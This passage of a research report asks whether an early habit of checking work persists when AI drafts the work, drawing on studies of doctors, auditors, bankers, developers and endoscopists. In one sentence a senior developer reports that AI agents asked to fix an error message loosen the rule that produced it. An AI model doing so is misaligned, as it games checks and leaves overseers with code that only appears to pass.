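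The 1,146 internists who had stayed where they trained showed no difference in restraint between intensive and less intensive regions after adjustment for their first scores. Weng and colleagues think constant surroundings may reinforce whatever ability a person had at the start. But staying did not protect these doctors' overall scores, which were lower in intensive regions.

Doctors also choose where to go. Of the 464 movers who ended up in the most intensive fifth of regions, 231 had trained in regions of that kind and only 32 had trained in the least intensive. Few doctors, then, had learned restraint and moved to the most intensive regions, though they would tell us the most about a careful manager at a lax bank. Perhaps such doctors see what the place is like and turn the job down.

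### Why the results differ

Doctors' behavior changed within a year of a move, while their ability differed only slightly after ten years. These results are compatible because an exam tests ability without most of the pressures a doctor faces at work. A doctor taking an exam has no colleagues to fit in with, no impatient patients, and a strong reason to give the right answer. At work, the same doctor may know that a sore knee doesn't need a scan but order one anyway because everybody at her clinic does.

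If that is right, review skill would outlast the inclination to review, and a bank could revive checking quickly as long as it still employed people who had once learned how to do it. But no one has measured both the skill and the inclination in the same doctors. Choosing an answer on an exam also differs considerably from finding an error that nobody has pointed out.

The slow fading in Chen and colleagues' data is harder to reconcile with the sudden and final adjustment in Molitor's. The apparent fading may only be a difference between cohorts, or both findings may be true. If the cardiologist's remaining 4 to 8 points wore off evenly over sixteen years, she would lose a quarter to half a point a year, which a study that followed her for a few years could easily miss. People would then adjust most of the way at once and the rest of the way very slowly. To check this by converting Chen's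 29% into a share of habit retained, one would also need to know how far apart the training regions were to begin with.

The amount of adjustment should depend on how much of the surroundings has changed. Doctors who changed practice group but stayed at the same hospital adjusted less than cardiologists who moved to a new region. Doyle and Staiger also note that Molitor's cardiologists responded more strongly to differences between hospitals than to differences between regions. A regional average includes places a doctor may never visit, whereas she works in her hospital every day. By the same reasoning, the habits of a manager's own team would matter more than those of her industry, and an average for the whole banking sector would be a poor measure of the pressure she is under.

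### When an old habit fits new conditions

Tilcsik (2014), in *Imprint-environment Fit and Performance*, tested his earlier proposition about the fit between an imprint and present conditions. He followed professionals at two information technology services firms over time and interviewed some of the people there. He studied how well off the firm was when each person joined, and found that people performed better in later periods when the firm was similarly well off.

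Part of the reason is that people who start in lean times learn different ways of solving problems and dealing with clients than those who start in rich times. In an interview, Tilcsik gives the example of someone who joins during a lean period, becomes wary of risk, and is at a disadvantage later when the work requires taking risks. The strength of the effect also depended on how far into their careers people were when they joined, and on what they learned from colleagues with their own imprints.

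One implication is what Tilcsik calls a "curse of extremes". Suppose we rate a firm's fortunes from 1 (very lean) to 5 (very rich), and the four years after three people join are rated 2, 3, 4 and 3:

| Rating when the person joined | Mismatch in each later year | Average mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3, 2, 1, 2 | 2 |

Someone who joined in the best year does as badly as someone who joined in the worst, because most years are like neither. Tilcsik advises joining a firm at a time typical of the years to come, though such a time is hard to identify in advance.

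These professionals stayed with the same employer while its fortunes changed. That makes them a closer match than the doctors for managers whose own workplace has adopted AI. It also means the study can't show that the imprint would have survived a change of employer.

### A careful reviewer at a bank that has stopped reviewing

Suppose a manager moves from a bank where people open the accounts behind 90% of loan memos to one where they open them for 20%. If she adjusted as Molitor's cardiologists did, she would open the accounts for 34% to 48% of memos within a year. She would have lost most of her habit but would still check about twice as often as her new colleagues. The true figure could be lower, since checking is tedious and nobody pays her extra for it, or higher, if she learned the habit in her first job and early habits are harder to lose.

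What is left of the habit would probably hurt her performance, at least if her new bank measures it by the number of memos she approves. On Tilcsik's account, this is because her first employer prepared her for different conditions.

She may respond by checking less, or by leaving. If the careful people leave, or see what the bank is like and never apply, review there can fall well below what the estimates for movers suggest, even though no individual has changed much. Studies of people who moved and stayed would miss this, because the people who couldn't bear the new place have left. Young and colleagues found a weaker pull in mixed workplaces, which suggests that having a few colleagues who still checked would also help her.

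Her habit would fit again if conditions changed back, for instance after a large loss or a visit from the regulator. The doctors who moved adjusted in both directions, so if a bank began to insist on review, people would probably start reviewing work again within months. Whether they found any problems would depend on how much review skill they had left.

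## Whether a habit of checking can be formed early: auditors and investment bankers

Unlike the doctors, auditors review other people's work for a living. Before a company publishes the accounts its staff have prepared, auditors examine them and can press for corrections or decline to give a clean report. Their professional standards require "professional skepticism", meaning a questioning mind and a critical attitude to evidence. If early working life can imprint an inclination to check, the effect should be visible in auditors.

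### Auditors who started in a downturn

He, Kothari and colleagues (2018), in *Long-Term Impact of Economic Conditions on Auditors' Judgment*, tested this in China by comparing engagement partners who entered the profession during an economic downturn with those who entered in better times. Engagement partners are the senior auditors who lead an audit and answer for its result. The approach is similar to the one Schoar and Zuo used for recession CEOs, and Zuo worked on both studies.

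When an auditor finds an error and the company corrects it before publication, outsiders normally see only the corrected accounts. China was a good place to study auditors because the researchers had Chinese data on these corrections, known as audit adjustments, and on the auditors' personal histories.

They expected downturns to teach skepticism because in bad times a company's performance is harder to judge and its executives are under more pressure to embellish the results. A trainee might absorb skepticism passively, or see its value and work to acquire it.

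The sample covered 8,163 audits from 2006 to 2011. Partners who had started in downturns made adjustments more often, and the effect was larger if the downturn had been more severe. When they made no adjustment, they were more likely to issue a modified opinion, which expresses some reservation about the accounts. Their clients were also less likely to misstate their accounts or face action from the regulator. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Economic Conditions Affect Auditors’ Judgment*, the researchers' own summary, gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so it doesn't show whether a client would notice the difference between the two kinds of partner.

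The results are more convincing together than separately. Having worse clients would explain why auditors who started in a downturn made more adjustments, but those clients should also have broken the rules more often, and they did not.

Auditors who entered the profession when investigations of audit failures were common also became more skeptical than their peers. As trainees, they had seen what happens to auditors who miss something. A bank trainee whose first year includes an inquiry into an AI-drafted memo that nobody read might learn the same lesson. This gives some support to the adaptation view, since people who start their careers with AI can learn from such a scandal as well as anyone else.

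### What else could explain the difference

Auditors who started in a downturn seem to have questioned good and bad news alike. They made more adjustments in both directions, small and large, whereas pessimism would mostly have led them to push reported profits down.

These partners billed slightly more hours, though they didn't charge higher fees. The difference in adjustments remained after the researchers accounted for hours, so it probably comes from how the partners used their time. To make an adjustment, an auditor has to look in the right place, recognize the error and hold firm when the client objects. Someone who learned during a slump how companies hide bad debts would find more errors even if she were no more suspicious than her colleagues. The researchers call the imprint skepticism, but with their data they can't fully separate the inclination to check from review skill.

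The difference between partners who started in a downturn and other partners was no smaller at large audit firms, even though these firms' standard procedures and strong internal controls might be expected to make partners behave alike. This is evidence against the incentives view, but it is not decisive, because partners in the same firm can still have different clients and face different pressure to keep them.

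Selection is harder to rule out, because audit firms may hire fewer people in a downturn and pick the most skeptical. The researchers found no systematic differences between downturn hires and others in what an employer could see at the time: degrees, the reputation of the university, whether the applicant had majored in accounting, gender and membership of the Chinese Communist Party. They also argue that employers can't select for skepticism because they can't observe it in an applicant. But an interviewer may learn things that the data don't include, and auditing may attract more cautious graduates when other jobs are scarce. The sample also includes only people who became partners, and the researchers found that the economy at the start of an auditor's career affected her later career path, which partly explained her adjustments.

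The researchers warn in their CLS Blue Sky Blog post that the link is not necessarily causal, because companies don't get their audit partners at random. A company with something to hide may press the audit firm for a lenient partner. Suppose a strict and a lenient partner each audit 100 companies, 20 of which would break the rules if they could. The strict partner fails to stop a fifth of these and the lenient partner half, so 4 of the strict partner's clients break the rules and 10 of the lenient partner's do. If 10 of the risky companies then move from the strict partner to the lenient one, the figures become 2 and 15, so the gap grows from 6 to 13 even though neither partner has become more or less strict.

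The researchers point out that companies would have no reason to shop for partners unless partners already differed. Shopping could therefore exaggerate the effect on clients' behavior, but it could hardly create the difference between partners.

The study also offers some evidence of a sensitive period. A slump affects everyone working at the time, including auditors who started ten years earlier in a boom. If it had the same lasting effect on all of them, those older auditors would be as skeptical as the trainees who started during the slump. The first years therefore seem to matter more, but the evidence is only suggestive because some of the partners in the comparison started after the slump.

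### Replications, and lessons learned later

The evidence from other countries is thin. *Long-term effect of economic status on auditors' professional skepticism*, a study of companies on the Iraqi stock exchange from 2011 to 2021, reports that economic conditions when an auditor started work affected their later judgments. But its abstract closely follows the Chinese study's conclusions and gives no effect sizes, so it adds little.

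A broader review suggests that findings about individual partners are often fragile. Hardies, Hossain and Chapple (2021), in *Archival research on audit partners*, examined 42 studies of whether partners' characteristics affect the quality of audits. Of these, 24 did nothing specific about the fact that partners and clients are not randomly matched. The results for years of experience were inconsistent. More experienced partners charged lower fees in Belgium and higher fees in France and the United States, while studies in Australia and Sweden found no difference. (Researchers often use fees as a rough measure of the work that goes into an audit.)

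Hardies and colleagues then analysed Australian data. When they considered gender alone, women partners' fees were about 4% higher than men's. The difference disappeared when they added five other characteristics, but reappeared when they looked at companies that had switched between a female and a male partner. The effect of starting in a downturn might be just as sensitive to the method.

They recommend studying companies that have to change audit partners because the law limits how long one can stay. For the downturn effect, that would mean comparing adjustments before and after the arrival of a partner who started work in a downturn, much as Schoar and Zuo did with CEOs. The company couldn't keep a lenient partner just because it liked her, though it might still influence the choice of her successor.

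Other research shows that auditors go on learning to be careful long after their first years:

- *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (2019) studied auditors who had a client involved in a major environmental accident. They worked harder on their other clients afterwards, judging by their fees and the time they took to report.
- *Learning from Client Bankruptcies* used 44,196 yearly observations of American companies from 2003 to 2018. Audit offices that had seen a client go bankrupt had 25% fewer restatements, which are corrections to accounts already published, and charged 5.6% more.
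- Liu and Tong, in *The Effect of Public Firm Audit Regulation on Private Firm Auditing*, found that rules for the audits of public companies also improved the audits of private ones, because the same partners did both.

These results are consistent with an early imprint, but they make it less important for forecasting. If a shock can make a fifty-year-old auditor more careful, a bank doesn't depend entirely on what its managers learned at twenty-three. However, the audit offices that became more careful after a bankruptcy also lost clients and market share, probably because the failure hurt their reputation.

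The same study describes research by Guo and colleagues on former partners of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Between 2017 and 2020, these partners still delivered better audits than others and charged more for them. The effect looks like a career imprint because it lasted fifteen years after they left the firm, but it could have come from the firm's training or from watching the firm collapse. The partners who were still in the profession by then may also have been the most careful ones already.

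### Learning that checking does not pay

Early working life can also teach people not to check. NC State (2021) describes experiments by Joseph Brazel and colleagues on what they call costly skepticism, where an auditor spends time and money following up a warning sign and finds nothing wrong. An employer that wants careful auditors should presumably reward this, since nobody can know in advance which warning signs will point to an error.

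When the researchers rewarded practising auditors for being skeptical, the auditors became less likely to follow up warning signs. They were surprised to receive the reward and preferred to quit while they were ahead. A second experiment, with 36 professionals and 52 accounting graduate students, gave the same result for the professionals, but rewarded students became more likely to follow up warning signs. Brazel concludes that the professionals' reaction was learned, and that employers sometimes discourage auditors from being skeptical.

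The groups were small, and students differ from auditors in age as well as experience. But if Brazel is right, the Chinese result shows only one way a first job may shape an auditor. Starting in a slump may teach her that doubt is useful, but starting under tight budgets may teach her that it gets her into trouble, and either lesson could last.

This is discouraging for a bank that wants managers to check AI drafts. As AI improves, a larger share of checks will find nothing, so if an employer values only the errors people find, skepticism will almost always count against the employee. The experiments also suggest that a bonus can't quickly undo this. Staff who have spent years learning that fruitless checks annoy their boss may dismiss the first reward as luck.

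### Four groups in an investment bank

The auditor studies compare people many years after they were trainees, so they can't show how trainees learn to doubt. Anthony (2021), in *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, observed the process directly. She spent two years studying how four groups in one investment bank used software that structures and processes financial data, to find out when bankers "black box" such a tool, meaning they trust it without understanding how it works.

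All the groups took steps to confirm that an analysis was trustworthy, but they divided the work in two different ways:

| | Partitioned groups | Co-construction groups |
|---|---|---|
| Junior bankers | Assemble the data and run the tools | Assemble the data, run the tools and interpret the results |
| Senior bankers | Interpret the results | Interpret the results and give feedback on the juniors' reasoning and choices |
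| Understanding of the tools | Juniors and seniors both take the algorithms for granted | Bankers are aware of the algorithms and how they might affect the results |

Anthony was surprised to find that people could check an analysis without understanding the calculations behind it. In an invented example, a tool estimates a company's value by comparing it with similar companies, but by default leaves out any that made a loss, so the estimate is too high. In a partitioned group, the junior confirms that the data are complete and the totals agree, and the senior confirms that the value seems plausible and fits what she knows of the client. Both have done their checks properly, but neither has asked which companies the tool left out. If the junior had to explain what the estimate meant and why those companies were a fair comparison, one of them would be more likely to notice the omission.

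Black boxing affected the groups' analyses and limited how much expertise the juniors developed, with consequences for their careers. The seniors in the partitioned groups trusted the tools as blindly as their juniors did. This is a difficulty for the formation view, which relies on experienced people to notice a machine's mistakes.

In her earlier dissertation, *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* (2018), Anthony notes that such tools contain assumptions that workers used to make themselves. Her bankers also had no physical test for their results, such as loading a beam until it bends. An error in a valuation or a loan memo can therefore go unnoticed for years.

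Leaving interpretation to seniors has another weakness, because the preparer's view of the work influences the reviewer's. The American Accounting Association describes a study by Hoffman and Frank in which a preparer's bias impeded auditors' judgment even when the preparer had admitted to it. By analogy, a note at the bottom of an AI-drafted memo warning of possible mistakes might do little to protect the manager who reads it.

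Anthony's four groups all belonged to one bank, so differences between employers can't explain what she found. But the groups may have attracted different people or done different kinds of deals, and four groups are too few to rule this out. The study also doesn't show whether juniors from the co-construction groups kept questioning their tools after they moved to other firms. He and colleagues have evidence that skepticism lasts, but not of how people acquire it or fail to, which Anthony does show. Taken together, the two studies make it reasonable to expect that a junior who has to defend her interpretations for three years will carry some of that habit into management, but no study has yet followed anyone from such a group to a senior post.

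### From accounts to AI drafts

The auditors' skepticism may be less useful against AI, because something has to prompt it. Xu and Yang's *It Doesn’t Make Sense* summarizes interviews in which auditors told stories about being skeptical. Their skepticism was much like trying to make sense of something puzzling, and it developed as they talked to their team and the client. An evasive answer or a colleague's frown can prompt it. A fluent AI-written memo gives no such signals, and the person who submitted it may know no more about the figures than the reader does.

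A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a skeptical manager follows up 80% of warning signs and her colleague 50%, and that following up always reveals the error. Then

share of errors found = share that come with a warning sign × share of signs followed up

If 60% of the errors in human drafts come with a warning sign, the skeptic finds 48% of all errors in those drafts and her colleague finds 30%. If only 20% of the errors in AI drafts come with a warning sign, she finds 16% and her colleague finds 10%. With the same skepticism, she finds 18 more errors per hundred than her colleague in human drafts, but only 6 more in AI drafts.

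A manager who opens the company's accounts every time doesn't depend on warning signs. For reviewing AI drafts, an imprinted routine would therefore be more useful than an imprinted suspicion. The Chinese study doesn't show whether managers who started their careers in a downturn had the routine or the suspicion.

A routine takes time, however, and auditors have far more of it for each piece of work than the bank manager with forty memos a day, who has a few minutes for each. In the Australian data that Hardies and colleagues analysed, the average partner was responsible for between three and four listed companies a year, and she had a team to examine the details. A habit formed on three or four large jobs a year may not survive the bank manager's pace.

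Much of an audit's quality also depends on people below the partner. *Individual Auditor Turnover and Audit Quality* used the resumes of more than 65,000 American auditors and found that offices with higher turnover had more restatements, mainly because people with four to eight years of experience left. A bank that stopped hiring trainees in 2026 because AI could write the memos would lack people with that much experience from about 2030, long before its managers trained before AI retired.

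It may be possible to prompt doubt instead of waiting for it to arise. Backof, Carpenter and Thayer (2018), in *Auditing Complex Estimates*, found that it helped to have auditors think about how a company's managers had arrived at an assumption. A manager reading an AI-drafted memo could likewise ask how the AI got from the company's accounts to its earnings figure. For the furniture maker, that question leads to the warehouse sale. This approach doesn't depend on a career imprint, but it does require somebody to keep asking the question.

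Anthony's result probably carries over better, because it concerns the division of work rather than a particular tool. When AI assembles the data and drafts the interpretation, a junior who only passes the memo on has even less to learn from than a junior in a partitioned group. Her manager is then the only person who interprets the data, and has to work from a memo that already contains the AI's interpretation.

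The bankers in the co-construction groups could at least learn what their tools calculated. *Working and Organizing in the Age of the Learning Algorithm* (Faraj, Pachidi and Sayegh, 2018) lists "black-boxed performance" among four distinctive features of learning algorithms. A bank's staff can't trace how a language model classified a warehouse sale as ordinary earnings, but they can work out the earnings from the accounts and compare. Co-construction with AI would therefore mean that juniors understand the loan well enough to defend or reject the memo, even though neither they nor their managers understand the model.

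Employers may find it harder to teach such habits than they once did. Malsch, Couchoux and Daoust interviewed 31 junior auditors and partners at Canada's four largest accounting firms between 2021 and 2023, according to Canadian Accountant. The firms had begun to lose influence over young professionals because the job market and newcomers' expectations of work had changed. If trainees leave sooner or identify less with the firm, they are less likely to adopt its way of checking.

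Co-construction also takes senior staff time. If the bank manager spent twenty minutes discussing each memo with the junior responsible for it, forty memos a day would take more than thirteen hours. She could discuss three in an hour, preferably without telling the juniors in advance which three.

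## Whether people trained before AI go on checking its work

Nearly everyone who manages people today learned to work before generative AI, so how they treat its output is the most direct evidence on whether an early habit of checking work carries over to AI. The evidence comes mostly from surveys and small experiments. No published study appears to separate the effect of having trained before AI from the effects of age and rank.

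### Managers who let AI decide

In July 2026 the résumé company ResumeTemplates surveyed 1,000 American managers at companies with more than 500 employees who used AI to help make decisions about their staff. According to *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026), 43% had let AI make a layoff decision without any human review, and 17% did so often or all the time. Participants had to be at least 25, and few people in their mid-twenties run teams at companies of this size, so most of these managers must have started work before 2023. Many of them have still let AI decide layoffs without review, whatever their first jobs taught them about checking.

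The published results divide managers by their confidence in AI's layoff decisions, but not by age or years in the job. Among managers who were very confident in those decisions, 80% had at some point let AI make decisions without review. The share was 52% among those who were somewhat confident, 14% among those with little confidence, and 3% among those with none. Trust may lead managers to skip review, but skipping review also preserves trust, because managers who don't check AI's decisions won't find its mistakes.

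Most of these managers would probably still call themselves careful, since 91% said they would override a layoff recommendation they disagreed with. But that willingness doesn't help unless a manager has formed her own opinion of who should be laid off, which is most of the work of reviewing.

The survey has no baseline, and some of these managers may have approved the personnel department's lists unread long before AI drew them up. Only managers who already used AI for staff decisions could take part, so 43% is not an estimate for managers in general. An earlier survey of 1,342 managers, Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI to Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, similarly found that more than one in five frequently let AI make final decisions without human input. In Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025), Resume Builder's chief career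 adviser, Stacie Haller, says organizations are probably pressing managers to find uses for AI. The incentives view would predict such pressure, but Haller was guessing that it exists.

*When AI performs, what remains* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers that found a similar link to confidence. People with more confidence in generative AI said they did less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in themselves said they did more.

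Early training could plausibly build this kind of self-confidence. The bank manager who spent three years analysing company accounts has good reason to trust her own reading of them. But five hundred clean memos will have raised her confidence in the AI as well, and the survey doesn't show which matters more in someone who has both. The survey also relied on workers' descriptions of their own thinking, and a person can think hard about a memo and still miss the warehouse sale.

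### Developers who review AI-written code

Software developers routinely review one another's code, which makes it easier to compare people with different amounts of experience. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who "vibe code", which means telling an AI in plain language what a program should do and judging the result mainly by running it. A third were professional developers, a third novices and a third untrained. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked AI-written code before using it. The most common answer among novices was "often", and only the untrained group included people who said they never checked.

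The three groups were broadly similar in age, so age probably doesn't explain the difference. But the professionals didn't have a clear advantage on every measure. They were not clearly less likely than the others to say they ran code without checking it first, or trusted code they didn't fully understand.

Fawzy and colleagues then controlled for how long and how heavily each person had used AI, and how many hours a week they still coded without it. With these controls, being a professional no longer predicted how often someone checked, but people who currently did more coding without AI checked more. On this evidence, the bank manager's three years of training from 2004 might matter less than whether she still works through a set of accounts herself now and then.

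The link between coding by hand and checking is a correlation, and people who like to check may also like to write code by hand. Professionals may keep coding by hand because of how they trained, in which case adjusting for hours spent coding by hand would hide part of the effect of their training. The experience groups were also a little unstable, since 25 of the 96 people who classified their own experience twice, about four weeks apart, gave a different answer the second time.

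There is less evidence from observed behavior. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to record how reviewers read code, some of it labeled as written by a language model. Some reviewers looked for different faults in the labeled code, depending largely on how much they trusted AI and what they had seen it do. A test manager with six years of experience trusted AI-written code more than human code. A developer with only two years suspected that AI-written code would pass the automated tests and still be logically wrong. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but long experience evidently doesn't guarantee suspicion of AI.

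In the experiment reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), the author's rank biased reviewers' judgment of code, but being told that the author had used AI did not. Reviewers rated the same code as less readable, less secure and of lower quality when they thought a junior had written it, though they left no more comments on it. Senior and junior reviewers did not clearly differ in this respect. If managers behave similarly, they may read a trainee's AI-drafted memo more skeptically than a trusted analyst's, even when the same AI wrote both.

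Experienced developers know of faults that beginners might accept. A senior developer interviewed for *From Junior to Senior* (2026) warned that AI agents, asked to fix an error message, will loosen the rule that produced it. Another said that AI can produce so much code that reviewers become exhausted and let through things they shouldn't. Developers trained to find such faults may still lack the time to look for them.

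### Experience and the reluctance to take advice

*Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* (Allen and Choudhury, 2022) examines how experience affects people's use of a machine's advice, through an experiment with 154 technical support staff at a large Indian technology company. The company had more than 7,000 sets of written instructions for fixing recurring problems, and finding the right one could take half an hour. A new machine learning tool suggested likely instructions and carried out the set the worker chose. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time. Most workers solved four problems by hand and nearly identical versions of them with the tool.

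Only workers with moderate experience solved significantly more problems with the tool than without it. The least experienced did worse with it, and those with ten or more years of experience did about equally well either way.

In the logs, both the newest and the most experienced workers often turned down correct suggestions, leaving the problem for someone to solve by hand later. They seem to have had different reasons. Difficulty probably put off the newest workers, since the problems they turned down took their peers about nine minutes longer than the ones they attempted. The most experienced turned down easy and hard problems alike. But when workers attempted a problem with the tool, those with more experience were more likely to solve it.

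Allen and Choudhury conclude that experience makes people better at judging a machine's advice but more averse to taking it. In interviews, experienced workers said the tool showed them too little for them to run its instructions blindly, and they felt they would be held responsible if an important server went down. Allen and Choudhury cite research by Logg and colleagues in which national security professionals discounted advice from both people and algorithms, and made worse forecasts as a result.

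Someone who holds the formation view might find this reluctance reassuring, but refusing advice is not the same as reviewing it well. A good reviewer sends back wrong work and lets sound work through, so we need to compare two rates:

discrimination = share of wrong memos sent back − share of sound memos sent back

Suppose three managers each receive 100 AI-drafted memos, of which 10 are wrong.

| | Wrong memos sent back (of 10) | Sound memos sent back (of 90) | Discrimination |
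|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distrusts AI and sends back every second memo | 5 | 45 | 0 |
| Opens the accounts | 8 | 9 | 0.7 |

The manager who distrusts AI does no better than a coin toss at picking out bad memos, though she may look vigilant because she stops five of them. Her staff have to redo 45 memos that had nothing wrong with them, and they may learn to ignore her objections.

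The organizers made sure that the tool's list always included the right instructions, so workers never needed to reject the whole list. The experiment therefore measured how often experienced people refused good advice, but not how often they would notice that every suggestion was wrong. The better results on attempted problems are more encouraging, since workers had to choose the right instructions and correct any wrong settings. However, that comparison was exploratory and leaves out the problems people turned down.

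Experienced people can also accept too much of an AI's work. Riva and colleagues describe the introduction of an AI assistant for 5,172 customer-support agents. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly, possibly because they accepted suggestions worse than what they would have written themselves.

The support staff's sense of accountability fits the incentives view. People higher up have more to lose from a crash, so they may hesitate because of their current position rather than their early training. All the workers were between 23 and 35 and had started work before generative AI existed, so the study compares more and less experienced members of the same cohort. The experiment lasted only four hours, which is too short to show whether the experienced workers would have become less cautious once the tool had been right for a few months.

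### Endoscopists before and after AI

Medicine has better evidence on whether people lose the habit of looking carefully. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly use such a system perform when it is off.

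Four Polish colonoscopy centers introduced AI at the end of 2021 but used it only on some days. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards.

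The margin of error on that 6-percentage-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Patients seen after AI was introduced were slightly younger and more often men, but the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They also excluded each center's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to AI.

Still, the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never got AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation, other trends or changes in the mix of patients could explain the fall. For more than a third of the patients, Budzyń and colleagues didn't know the reason for the examination. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly less serious growths. But advanced adenomas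 were too rare for the study to rule out a sizable change.

A real fall could have causes other than a loss of skill. Doctors who are used to having AI mark the screen may search less actively, and one study found that their eyes moved a shorter distance when they used it. Something similar can happen within minutes. In experiments by Riva and colleagues, 1,222 people solved short arithmetic and reading problems, some with an AI assistant. When the researchers removed the assistant after about ten minutes, its users solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had it. People don't forget arithmetic in ten minutes, so effort or motivation is a more likely cause.

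*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial with more reassuring results. The researchers followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

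| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. Their apparent gain after they stopped using it almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Of the six experienced doctors, three found more polyps at the end than at the beginning and three found fewer.

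Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains why their results differ from the Polish ones. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The loss could therefore be temporary. But the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a lasting fall among the experienced doctors from 28.3% to about 23%, and because it counted only larger polyps, it could have missed a decline in finding small ones.

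*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarizes a three-year study of 53 doctors who did 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in the examinations they did without AI. Weaker doctors showed no significant change. This is a problem for the timing explanation, because these doctors also worked both with and without AI over the same period. However, the doctors may have improved with practice over the three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

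One study found a clear fall and two did not. The Polish result is a good reason to suspect that AI can weaken experienced people's attention within months, but not enough to establish it.

The AI that endoscopists use also differs from AI that drafts loan memos, because it helps with the search instead of producing work for someone to check. The closest equivalent at a bank would be software that highlights doubtful figures. A manager who relied on it might read less carefully when it was off. She might also overlook the warehouse sale while the software was on, because it hadn't highlighted the sale. The colonoscopy studies don't test that second possibility.

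### Managers who let their judgment lapse

Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues apply the idea of deskilling to managers in a paper in the *Academy of Management Review*. They are concerned with "managerial phronesis", the practical wisdom that managers gain from experience, reflection and dealing with people. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* describes what they call "epistemic de-skilling", in which people who leave too much of their thinking to generative AI gradually lose the ability to know and understand things.

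The process is most likely to start when a manager is very short of time and uses AI as a shortcut. She stops asking important questions, seeking other opinions and learning from what happens to real people. As a result, she understands her staff and customers less well and depends more on the AI's answers, which lack the context she has lost.

Lindebaum and colleagues also describe a more demanding process in which AI improves judgment. An AI often can't explain its answer well, so a manager who knows she will have to justify her decision has to fill the gaps herself, and may discover why the answer is right or wrong. For example, if the bank manager has to defend the furniture maker's loan before a committee, she needs to ask where the company's earnings came from, and is likely to find out about the warehouse.

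This theory needs testing on managers. In a survey by the technology firm GoTo, half of employees said they were too dependent on AI (HR Dive, 2026), but feeling dependent is weak evidence of having lost an ability.

According to the theory, whether a manager keeps or loses her judgment depends on time pressure and accountability, which come from her current job and not from the year she started work. A manager trained in 2004 could lose her judgment in a department that sends her forty memos a day and regain some of it in one where she has to defend every loan. Her early training would affect how much judgment she started with, but wouldn't prevent her from losing it.

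### Formation or incentives

The formation view is right about the pre-AI cohort only if its members keep both the inclination and the skill to review AI's work. There is little sign that early training protects the inclination. Many managers in this cohort already let AI make decisions without review, and how often they do so depends heavily on how much they trust it. The doctors in Poland had decades of practice at searching without help, but if the fall in detection was real, three months with AI were enough to make them search less well. The cardiologists who moved to another region also adjusted most of the way to their new surroundings within a year.

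If experienced people quickly stop checking AI's work, human review could decline sharply while they are still in charge, and keeping them in their posts for another ten years would not preserve it.

The evidence fits the formation view better on skill. Experienced support staff made better use of a tool's suggestions when they were willing to try them. The experienced doctors in Norway did about as well without AI after the trial as before it. In an experiment with patent lawyers that Riva and colleagues describe, senior lawyers had the clearest advantage on a later task without AI.

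The incentives view doesn't easily explain the Polish result, though it does explain why accountable people hesitate and overloaded people don't look. On a day without AI, a doctor had the same reasons to search carefully as before the system arrived. A missed growth was just as dangerous to her patients, and nothing in the study suggests that her pay or duties had changed. If she searched less carefully anyway, she had carried over a habit from the days when AI was on. Neither her early training nor her present incentives would explain that habit.

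Recent habits are easier to change than a person's first job. A bank could have its managers review some memos without AI every week, and Fawzy and colleagues' finding about unaided coding gives some reason to think this would help. But the doctors in Poland also worked without AI on some days, and that didn't prevent the fall. Practice may work only if managers find out what they missed. A doctor who overlooks a small adenoma usually doesn't learn of it that day, while a bank can plant an error in a memo and tell the manager within the hour if they missed it.

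It is also unclear how long skill lasts in people who rarely use it. The experienced doctors in Norway completed all three phases of their trial in about a year. A manager who trained in 2004, began approving AI-drafted memos in 2026 and retires in 2045 would have to keep her skill for 19 years.

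## Whether people who start work with AI learn to check it

The bank manager who trained in 2004 learned to review work and could lose that skill, but her successor, who started in 2024 and has used AI since his first week, may never learn it. Medical researchers cited by Riva and colleagues call this "never-skilling", to distinguish it from deskilling, the loss of a skill someone already had.

Nobody can yet observe how people who started work with AI behave as experienced managers, and beginners were poor reviewers long before AI. Several experiments have tested review skill, but the evidence on people's inclination to check comes mostly from interviews in which they describe their own habits.

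### Patent lawyers who reviewed without AI

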